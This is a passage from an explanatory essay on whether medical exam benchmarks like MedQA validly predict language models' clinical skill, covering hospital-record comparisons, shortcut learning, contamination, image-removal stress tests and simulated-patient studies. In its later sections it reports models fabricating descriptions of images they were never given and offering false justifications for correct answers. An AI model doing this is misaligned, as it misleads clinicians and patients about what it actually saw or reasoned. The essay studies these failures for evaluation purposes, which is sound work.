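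This effect matters across a health system, but it would be too small to notice in one doctor's work. If 10 in every 100 of one doctor's patients died, a 4% relative reduction would mean 9.6 deaths per 100 for a colleague who scored 20 points higher. The study was also observational, so the adjustments may have missed some differences between the patients of high and low scorers.

*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024), a later study of 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for five conditions, had similar results. Higher scores were associated with lower mortality and shorter stays, according to the exam's organization, USMLE (2023), which has an interest in the result.

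Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that medical exams are the wrong tests for models. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they consider current benchmarks a distraction that can't measure clinical ability. Exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases and reflect the knowledge of doctors but not of nurses and other staff. The article also cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data.

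Raji told Science News that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well even real doctors perform. The Pennsylvania studies are evidence against this, at least for large groups of doctors. The argument about models is stronger. Alaa and colleagues, who include Raji, see no compelling reason to assume that exam scores mean the same for models as for people. A model has had no supervised clinical placement, and nobody has established which of its abilities go together. The Pennsylvania studies can't fill this gap because they covered only human doctors.

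Researchers can, however, get some evidence about models that they can't get about people. Kane gives three reasons why it is hard to check a licensing exam against later practice. Success in a profession is hard to define and hard to measure fairly, and candidates who fail aren't allowed to practise, so nobody can compare them with those who pass. The third problem disappears when researchers test models with questions about old hospital records, because they can include models that failed the exam without putting any patient at risk.

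### Matching exam questions to hospital cases

Alaa and colleagues used records from a large American academic medical centre to test MedQA in this way. They classified the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis, then searched doctors' progress notes for ten cases in which that drug or diagnosis appeared under the heading "Assessment and Plan". For example, they would match a question whose answer was pulmonary embolism with ten patients whose doctors had written that diagnosis in their plans.

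For each model, they measured accuracy on the exam questions, accuracy on the hospital cases, and a conditional probability:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

If the exam predicted performance on these cases perfectly, α would be 1. A high α alone doesn't show that the exam is informative, though, because a model that is good at real cases would be right on most of them whether or not it had answered the exam question correctly. The useful comparison is with β, the model's chance of being right on the real case after a wrong exam answer. Alaa and colleagues don't report β, but it follows from their figures:

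real-case accuracy = (MedQA accuracy × α) + ((1 − MedQA accuracy) × β)

GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly, and after a correct exam answer it was right on 29% of real cases (α = 0.29). Correct exam answers therefore account for 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.21, of its 0.28 accuracy on real cases. The remaining 0.07 comes from the 29% of questions it got wrong, which means it was right on about 26% of real cases after a wrong exam answer (β ≈ 0.26). The exam answer was therefore almost no help in predicting its performance on real cases.

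Llama 3, a model from Meta, had a lower MedQA score of 0.54 but was right on 48% of real cases. Its chance of being right on a real case was 56% after a correct exam answer. After a wrong one, the same calculation, (0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56) ÷ 0.46, gives about 39%, so for this model the exam answer was informative.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Real-case accuracy | α: after a right exam answer | β: after a wrong exam answer (calculated) |
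|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct decision, because α is little higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases. But overall accuracy includes the cases that follow a correct exam answer, so this comparison understates how informative the exam is. The last four models in the table were at least twice as likely to get the real case right after a correct exam answer as after a wrong one. PMY MedLlama was about five times as likely, but this ratio is imprecise because the published figures are rounded and its β could be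 anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.13.

PMY MedLlama was wrong on more than half of the real cases for which it had answered the exam question correctly. Its exam answers gave a fair idea of its weakest topics, but its 75% score was a very poor guide to how often it would be right about a patient.

The models' ranking on MedQA also did not match their ranking on real cases. Llama 3 came sixth of the seven on MedQA and first on real cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on real cases. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.04, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Seven models are too few for a stable estimate, but these results give no reason to use MedQA to choose between them.

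Alaa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop in accuracy. MedQA offers a list of answers, and all the models did worse when the list was longer. The hospital notes also mentioned far more medical concepts than the vignettes did, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The researchers sorted both sets into 15 clinical scenarios and found that MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about managing treatment, which is a weakness in its content validity.

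The experiment was a proof of concept with serious weaknesses. Two cases can share an answer without requiring the same knowledge. An exam question might ask which drug to start after a heart attack, while the matching note mentions the same drug because the patient has taken it for ten years. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching on the answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity.

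GPT-4 also often gave no answer to real notes. If the researchers counted these cases as errors, its 28% partly reflects missing answers rather than wrong ones. For a clinic, no answer is less useful than a correct one but safer than a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure can't show how often each occurs. The study didn't report how well doctors do on the same notes. They would surely miss some too, so an α of 1 is an unrealistic standard.

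The models are also old, and newer ones may cope much better with hospital notes. The method is still useful because a hospital can repeat it with any model. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validity scores, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital. A clinic could then look for a benchmark that had predicted performance at hospitals with patients like its own.

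### A wider comparison with a narrower criterion

A much larger analysis, Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025), found more support for MedQA. Kim and Yoon collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies that each compared at least three models on a clinical task. They checked whether models with higher benchmark scores also did better on these tasks. Of the benchmarks they examined, MedQA tracked task performance most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.59.

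They describe the tasks as "real-world", but 66% of the evaluations were themselves multiple-choice. Exam questions and quizzes supplied 39% of the evaluations, clinical vignettes 39%, lists of questions that patients often ask 11%, and other sources 12%. Much of the 0.59 therefore measures how well one written test predicts another.

The correlation was weaker where the task looked less like an exam. It was 0.76 for specialist board exam questions and 0.54 for vignettes. It was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.48 for managing a patient's overall care, and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. The last two figures come from only 14 and 13 tasks. Tasks averaged fewer than four models each, so swapping two models in the ranking could change a task's correlation a great deal.

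The multiple-choice format is only part of the problem. When Kim and Yoon looked separately at evaluations in which people rated the models' answers, the correlation with MedQA scores was 0.55, only slightly lower than the 0.60 for multiple-choice tests. MedQA can therefore help predict how experts will rate a model's written answers, but experts who rate an answer on paper don't observe what happens to a patient.

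Medical educators accept similar evidence about their own exams. The editorial *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* discusses a study that compared an American licensing exam for osteopathic doctors with achievement tests in clinical subjects. The editorial treats the relationship between the two as evidence for extrapolation, Kane's step from the test to real work, although this study, too, compared written tests with each other. This matters less for human candidates because other studies connect licensing scores with patients' outcomes.

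Kim and Yoon also had to estimate the 42% of medical benchmark scores that nobody had published. When they hid some known scores and estimated those the same way, the average error was about two points, so the estimates probably don't invalidate their result. A more important limit is that a rank correlation doesn't measure how good the models are. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on an exam but are right about only 10%, 20% and 30% of patients. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, even though all three models would be too inaccurate for a clinic to use.

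This may be one reason the two studies give such different impressions of GPT-4. Kim and Yoon, drawing mostly on written tests, estimate that several versions of it match or exceed doctors. Alaa and colleagues found it right on 28% of hospital cases, using notes on which it often gave no answer. A clinic could not learn from either figure how GPT-4 would have performed with its own patients.

Kim and Yoon's results support using an exam score to rule out weak models. Their sample runs from small early models to GPT-4o, and across such a wide range, models with higher MedQA scores usually produce better written work.

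### Measuring models as psychologists measure people

Sun and colleagues propose using psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, to fix the inference from test scores to competence. Evaluators would first identify the abilities a medical model needs, then measure each with a suitable test. A model's level of each ability should predict how well it will do on any task that uses the same abilities, including untested tasks.

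One way to find these abilities is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences in a larger set of results. Sun and colleagues cite a study that applied it to language models' results on 27 cognitive tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. If this pattern holds, three scores describe a model almost as well as 27 do, and show its strengths and weaknesses better than one average.

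Sun and colleagues also recommend item response theory, which examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and her ability is two units above the difficulty, her chance rises to 88%. An evaluator who knows θ for a model could therefore estimate its chance of answering a new question of known difficulty correctly.

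Reading a model's exam score the way we read a doctor's assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone who takes the test. This is roughly true of doctors, since weak candidates usually miss the questions that good candidates miss. Models can depart from this pattern. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write one. Cambridge Judge Business School warns that a model can easily pass a medical exam and still make mistakes that a doctor with the same score would never make.

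Sun and colleagues caution that psychological constructs developed for people may not fully fit AI systems, and that evaluators will have to adjust both the constructs and the tests. The risk of a poor fit is greatest when evaluators start from a human trait such as empathy. To test empathy, Sun and colleagues suggest having a model talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. When a doctor handles such a conversation well, examiners have some reason to expect her to be kind to the next patient, because people's habits are fairly stable. They have less reason to expect this of a model whose behaviour can change with a small change in its instructions.

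Factor analysis is less exposed to this objection because it starts from the models' own results. In Kim and Yoon's data, MedQA had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with general benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics and programming. This suggests that machine abilities are correlated to some extent. But the pattern comes from comparing many models, and larger, newer models tend to be better at everything, so it doesn't show that a particular model that is good at vignettes can also read a drug chart. A factor structure found in one generation of models also may not hold for the next.

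Researchers could use differential item functioning analysis, a method from psychometrics, to test whether an exam score means the same thing for doctors and models. Examiners already use it to find questions that two groups answer at different rates even when the groups have the same overall ability. If many questions that are easy for doctors turned out to be hard for models with the same total score, or the reverse, the score would mean different things for the two groups.

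The result matters because Sun and colleagues want to use these predictions to decide when a person should check a model's work. In their long-term plan, a clinic would reject an answer when the model will probably fail, accept it when success is clearly predicted, and have staff review only the borderline cases. If a model's abilities are organized differently from a doctor's, it could make some of its worst mistakes on cases that look easy, which nobody would be checking.

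## Right answers reached for the wrong reasons

A model can answer a medical exam question correctly without seeing the question. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a benchmark in Persian and English, includes a trial in which models see only the four answer options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 35.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Medical ethics was the easiest field, at 46.8%. Whatever the question, an option that mentions informed consent is probably right, and one that tells the doctor to withhold information from a patient is probably wrong.

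### Shortcuts and contamination

The ethics options contain a shortcut, a cue that points to the right answer in the test but is not the medical reason for it. The horse Clever Hans used one when he watched his questioner's posture.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. A contaminated model can repeat a memorized answer. It might correctly name pulmonary embolism in an exam question but miss it in a real patient, because it learned the wording of the question rather than the signs of the disease.

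An evaluator can catch memorized answers by writing new questions. New questions won't expose a shortcut, though, if they contain the same cue as the old ones, such as correct options that are longer or more cautious than the rest. To expose the shortcut, she has to remove the cue, as Oskar Pfungst did when he tested the horse Clever Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models scored significantly higher on a benchmark when the prompt mentioned its name. The name contains no medical information, so the models had presumably met the benchmark in training and learned its questions, its general style or both. In practice, it is hard to separate the two.

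Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination indirectly. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 questions from each of the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of the Polish final exams for doctors and dentists. Each model tried to pick out a question's original wording from altered copies. The contamination estimates were about the same for all three years, though the 2026 estimates should have been much lower if the models had memorized the older exams. For Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out before the 2026 exam, the estimate was between 13.5% and 18% for that year and about 18% for 2015, so much of the estimate is probably noise.

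### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

The best-known example of shortcut learning in medical AI is from 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital system's X-rays than in another's, and a network could identify an image's hospital system almost without error. It could therefore score well by recognizing the hospital system, without learning much about what pneumonia looks like.

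Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 X-rays, of which 30 show pneumonia at the first hospital and one at the second. A system that flags every image from the first hospital and none from the second would catch 30 of the 31 cases, or 97%, and correctly clear 99 of the 169 patients without pneumonia. The same rule would provide no basis for flagging patients at a third hospital.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients often came from different collections, so anything that identified the collection, such as the lettering at the edge of the film, also predicted the diagnosis. These studies gave strong reasons to test imaging systems at hospitals that supplied none of their training data.

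Testing on new images doesn't help when the shortcut is in the questions. Asadi and colleagues showed this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public training questions, with the X-rays removed. On questions kept back for testing, it beat all the leading models that could process the X-rays, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore almost no evidence that a system can read an X-ray.

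### Taking the image away

Stress tests look for such cues in systems that people might use. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) built on a set of these tests that Microsoft Research introduced in a September 2025 preprint. Topol (2026), a cardiologist who worked on the Microsoft study, said the models are "not ready" when he announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* the following June.

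The Microsoft team first removed the images from quiz cases that the journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) publish for doctors. According to the preprint, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* cases. On 743 *NEJM* cases, it fell from 80.9% to 67.6%.

The small drop on *JAMA* reflects the quiz more than GPT-5. The team also had doctors rate several benchmarks, and the doctors judged most of the *JAMA* cases solvable from the text. A model that works out the diagnosis from a good written history is using a clinical skill, but not the skill of reading images.

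The researchers therefore picked out 175 *NEJM* questions by hand for which the image was essential. Each has five options, so a system that can't see the image should get about 20% right. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. To see how much of its score survived, chance has to come off both figures:

share of above-chance score kept = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

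GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the image and 66 without it, when guessing would give 35. Without the image, it therefore kept about 38% of its margin over guessing (17.7 of 46.3 percentage points).

| Model | With image | Without image | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 36% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 42% |
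| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | None, because it mostly refused |

The 38% is the share of the credit that a system could earn without seeing any images, so the original 66.3% is weaker evidence of skill with images than it looks. GPT-5 may still have used the image in every question when it had one.

Some of that credit may also be legitimate. Even when the text doesn't settle the diagnosis, a patient's age and the location of a rash make some diagnoses more likely, so a doctor without the picture would probably score above 20% too. The fairest comparison would be with doctors who answered the same 175 questions without the pictures.

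GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got six of the 175 right without the image because it often declined to choose an option. That is a sensible response to a missing image, but the accuracy figure makes GPT-4o look like the worst model in the table.

The Microsoft team's overall "robustness score" has the same flaw. One component drops when a model loses accuracy without the image, while another drops when it scores above chance on questions that need the image. On the first component, the published formula gives GPT-5 about 0.93 and GPT-4o about 0.88, so GPT-4o loses points for refusing to answer without the image. Reading each test separately is better than relying on the average.

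Refusals can also make a model look better at interpreting images than it is. Felizzi and colleagues gave four models 60 questions from Italian medical exams, all of which required an image, and repeated each run ten times. When they replaced the images with blank placeholders, GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 55.3%. They call this the strongest evidence of "visual grounding" among the four models, but also say the drop was so large largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. A model that refuses has noticed that the image is missing, but it may still be unable to interpret an image when given one.

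The other three models lost little. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 83.7% to 81.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82.8% to 77.2% and GPT-5-mini from 88.0% to 79.5%. All three stayed above 74.8%, the average human score on the Italian exam in 2024, though that average covers the whole exam rather than these 60 questions. Felizzi and colleagues didn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data, so memorized answers could explain part of the result.

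### Changing the options

GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image, and the Microsoft team looked for a cue in the answer options that could explain this. Reordering the options reduced GPT-5's accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%. Accuracy fell slightly less for some other models and not at all for o4-mini. GPT-5's loss of ten questions is only weak evidence that the position of the answer had helped. With the image, GPT-5 did slightly better after the reordering.

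Replacing the distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the correct option in place and replaced one, two, three or all four distractors.

| Options shown to GPT-5 | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One distractor replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
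| All four replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily to exactly the level expected from guessing as the wrong options were replaced. The question and the correct option had not changed, so neither could have been enough to identify the answer. The cue must have come from how the correct option compared with the original wrong ones. Perhaps it was the only option that fitted the wording of the question, or the others were diagnoses of the sort that quiz writers use as filler. The result also counts against the simplest kind of contamination. If GPT-5 had memorized which diagnosis went with which question, it could still have picked that diagnosis from a new list.

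With all four distractors replaced (right-hand column), GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it. Only the image can account for the difference, so GPT-5 did get useful information from the pictures. The preprint describes the new distractors as plausible, but they were evidently much easier to rule out by looking, so the 90.9% doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell apart two diseases that look alike.

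In another version, the team replaced one distractor with "unknown", which is arguably the honest answer when the image is missing. But without the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 37.1% to 45.7%. Ruling out "unknown" raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%, which would explain most of GPT-5's gain.

Medical students also learn to use exam cues, by eliminating weak options and distrusting ones that contain "always". But their licences don't depend on the exam alone, whereas a benchmark score is often the main evidence that a model has any skill.

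In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 text-only MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A clinical expert then checked whether this was now the only right choice, which left 68 questions. A model that has worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option, while one that matches familiar phrases to familiar questions may choose the closest remaining answer.

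PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked all of them to reason step by step. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* gives results for three of them. Of the 68 altered questions, DeepSeek got six wrong (9%), ChatGPT 18 (26%) and Llama 26 (38%). Scimex calls these wrong answers, but the figures may be how many fewer questions each model got right than in the original version, in which case the models' total errors would be higher.

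The altered questions may be harder for anyone. A candidate who is 60% sure of pulmonary embolism can choose it if it is listed. If it isn't, she has to decide whether pneumonia, which she thought unlikely, is still plausible enough to choose. Doctors would probably lose marks too, and without their scores on the same 68 questions, nobody can say how much of the models' loss comes from pattern matching. DeepSeek and Llama did, however, differ widely in how well they handled the same change.

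Another weakness of the design is that "None of the other answers" is correct every time, so a model that always chose it would get full marks without reading the questions. Lasik and colleagues saw something similar when they made the same change to Polish exam questions. MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on the altered questions than on the originals, and they found that it was overfitted to the option "None of the answers is correct". Mixing in questions where "none" is wrong would remove this shortcut from the test.

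### Swapping the image for another

When an image is missing, a model has to use the text. In its next test, the Microsoft team replaced the pictures in *NEJM* questions with ones that matched incorrect answer choices and left the text unchanged. A model that reads the picture should change its answer to match.

GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% after the image swap, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers treat a drop as a failure to follow the new image, which implies that they counted the new answer as correct. If so, GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

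The team suggests that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But some of the errors could also arise because the text still describes the original patient after the swap, so the history may point to one disease and the image to another. A careful doctor might trust the history and suspect that somebody had attached the wrong image. The test would be fairer if the text favored neither answer, or if the model could report that the evidence conflicted.

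### Whether the model's explanation settles the matter

Most current models can write out their reasoning, but the explanation may not show whether the answer came from a shortcut. The Microsoft team checked explanations by hand and found correct answers with wrong justifications, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, its later steps often built on the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy on the *NEJM* questions for every model except o4-mini.

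The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Felizzi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a blank placeholder in place of an electrocardiogram. The model described a slow heartbeat in which the upper chambers beat faster than the lower ones, diagnosed complete heart block and chose the correct answer, a pacemaker. An examiner who read only the answer and explanation would have passed it. In other cases, the same question with different images produced the same answer, supported by contradictory descriptions of the images.

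Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in medicine and other fields, and gave them to models without the images. The models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent brain scan, chest X-ray, electrocardiogram, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. It often replied that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's skin photograph fails to upload, the clinic could still receive a confident report of cancer.

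A fluent explanation therefore can't show that a model used the image. A doctor can still use the explanation to find errors, such as a described shadow on the left lung that isn't on the X-ray. But a false explanation doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because people also recognize things at a glance and then give poor reasons. A better check is to change the finding given in the explanation. If the explanation for a diagnosis of heart block is the rhythm, substituting a normal rhythm should change the diagnosis.

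### Whether newer models do better

All the models Bedi and colleagues tested were already old by the end of 2025, as were most of the Microsoft team's. Defenders of medical AI can reasonably say that a clinic can learn little from old failures about the systems now on sale. The Microsoft team's results include a clear improvement. On the 175 questions that need the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% when given it, compared with GPT-4o's 46.3%.

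Asadi and colleagues repeated the image test on models from late 2025. They report that leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without any images, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. These percentages don't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% on VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, because all its questions have a yes-or-no answer. A model that scores 70% on VQA-RAD with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

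They also published raw counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions with images and five answer options each. These counts allow the same calculation.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share of above-chance score kept (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with the images and lower without them, as would be expected if it had become better at reading images. The lower score without images could also mean that it responded more often that the image was missing, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, which contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without images was greater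 than its gain from having them.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of these three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The fall overstates the problem because the procedure also removes many sound questions. If three systems guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are also probably harder than average, since their text misled all three models. On a similar set about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the cleaning, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures, and they don't claim that models never use images.

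Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on text questions. The best, Alibaba's 2026 model Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on altered versions. The questions were altered in three ways. One replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". The other two required the model to list every correct statement or answer, with no credit for a partly correct list. Five statements allow 31 possible lists, so a lucky guess is rare. Much of the 30-point fall may therefore reflect stricter scoring rather than the loss of a shortcut.

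They also made some questions open-ended, leaving no options to exploit, and Qwen3.5-122B got 63.1% of these right. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers. In a check on 743 answers from four other models, it accepted 270 where medical experts accepted 220, so Qwen's true score may be somewhat lower. Even so, a model that can answer well over half of such questions without seeing any options must know a good deal of medicine.

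Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes described non-existent images more often than older versions did. Neither they nor Lasik and colleagues tested the leading commercial models of mid-2026, which may do much better. If those models do well on the published stress tests, evaluators will have to ask whether the altered questions have since entered the training data.

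## Tests that come closer to clinical work

The stress tests alter exam questions but keep their basic form, in which someone else has already taken the history, ordered the tests and decided which facts matter. Researchers have tried to test more of a doctor's job by releasing a case in stages, making the model question a patient, and giving it the records of real patients. These changes strengthen the weakest link in Kane's chain, from questions on paper to the same medical problems in practice. How much they strengthen it depends on how much help the test still gives the model and on who marks the answers.

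### Cases that unfold

When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor knows little beyond his age and complaint. She draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the pain, and uses it to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A standard vignette skips this stage because the results are already in the text. In an unfolding case, the candidate sees the results only after naming the conditions she would consider.

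Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 models 29 cases of this kind and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. The cases came from a medical reference work, the MSD Manual. Each began with basics such as age and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results, with questions along the way about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a model that failed on the differential still received the next batch of information. In a clinic, by contrast, a doctor who never thinks of a clot in the lung won't order the scan that would find it.

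All 21 models failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The hospital group reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, whereas HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports only that failure rates for the final diagnosis were below 40%.

The two figures may come from different scoring rules. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, the failure rate is the share of select-all-that-apply questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. A model therefore fails if it misses one of five correct conditions, or if it picks all five and adds a sixth. The models' overall accuracy of between 81% and 90% almost certainly includes partial credit, since models that failed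 four in five differentials could hardly average so high without it.

A model can judge most conditions correctly and still fail most questions. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so its failure rate is 80%. The headline result could therefore come from a model that is wrong about one or two conditions in ten. Doctors might also fail often if they had to get every condition right, but the study didn't include any.

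The mistakes may still be serious. 2 Minute Medicine reports that the models tended to settle on a single answer too early, also a recognized danger in human diagnosis. But a failure rate doesn't show whether a model left out a pulmonary embolism or added a harmless extra, and only the omission could kill a patient.

Rao and colleagues also combined the results into a score called PrIME-LLM, meant to stop a good final diagnosis from hiding weakness elsewhere. They plotted accuracy in five areas on the five axes of a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the axes are evenly spaced, this comes to:

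score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) ÷ 5

where each r is the accuracy in one area. Because the formula multiplies accuracies together, the scores look lower than the accuracies behind them. A model that was 80% accurate in every area would score 0.64, and one that was 88% accurate would score 0.77. The published scores run from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, so much of their apparent weakness comes from the formula. The order of the axes also matters. A model with two accuracies of 0.5 and three of 1 would score 0.65 if its weak areas were neighbours on the chart and 0.60 if they weren't.

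The uneven pattern is more informative than the exact score, and it has lasted. In 2023, the same hospital group's *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* found that ChatGPT did best on final diagnoses, scoring 76.9%, and worst on the initial differential diagnosis. Newer models do better overall. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and optional reasoning settings where they could, so a hospital that uses those features might get better results.

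*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tests a smaller step in the same process. Each of its 750 questions describes a patient, adds one new fact and asks how that fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. For instance, a swollen calf should make a clot in the lung more likely in a patient with chest pain. The scoring compares each answer with an expert panel's answers, which suits questions on which good doctors differ. GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams, but not senior residents or attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). Agreement with the panel is an imperfect measure of correctness, since the panel could be wrong about a patient and the model right.

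In all these tests, the case writer still decides what information the model receives next. For example, the writer reveals the swollen calf whether or not the model's own questions would have covered it.

### Patients who answer questions

When the patient is simulated, by an actor or a program, the model has to ask for the information it needs. The best-known test with actors is of AMIE, a research system that Google built for diagnostic conversations. Tao Tu and colleagues described it in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Actors played 159 cases from Canada, Britain and India in text chats, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the primary care doctors. Specialist doctors rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32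 qualities, and the actors rated them higher on 25 of 26.

This is far better evidence of skill in consultation than an exam score, because AMIE had to obtain the history itself, doctors faced the same cases, and the raters were people. The main objection is that doctors don't usually consult by typing. The design follows one of Firestone's rules for fair comparisons by giving the humans the machine's limits. It is fair for text consultation, but it can't show how AMIE compares with a doctor who can see that the patient is sweating. AMIE's longer and more carefully worded messages may also have impressed the raters more than a busy doctor's short ones.

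Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, got nearly the opposite result with general-purpose models. They tested ten models in Chinese on 3,661 multiple-choice questions, 70 cases from real outpatient records, and conversations with programs that played the same 70 patients. For comparison, six general practitioners answered 200 of the questions and completed all the cases and conversations.

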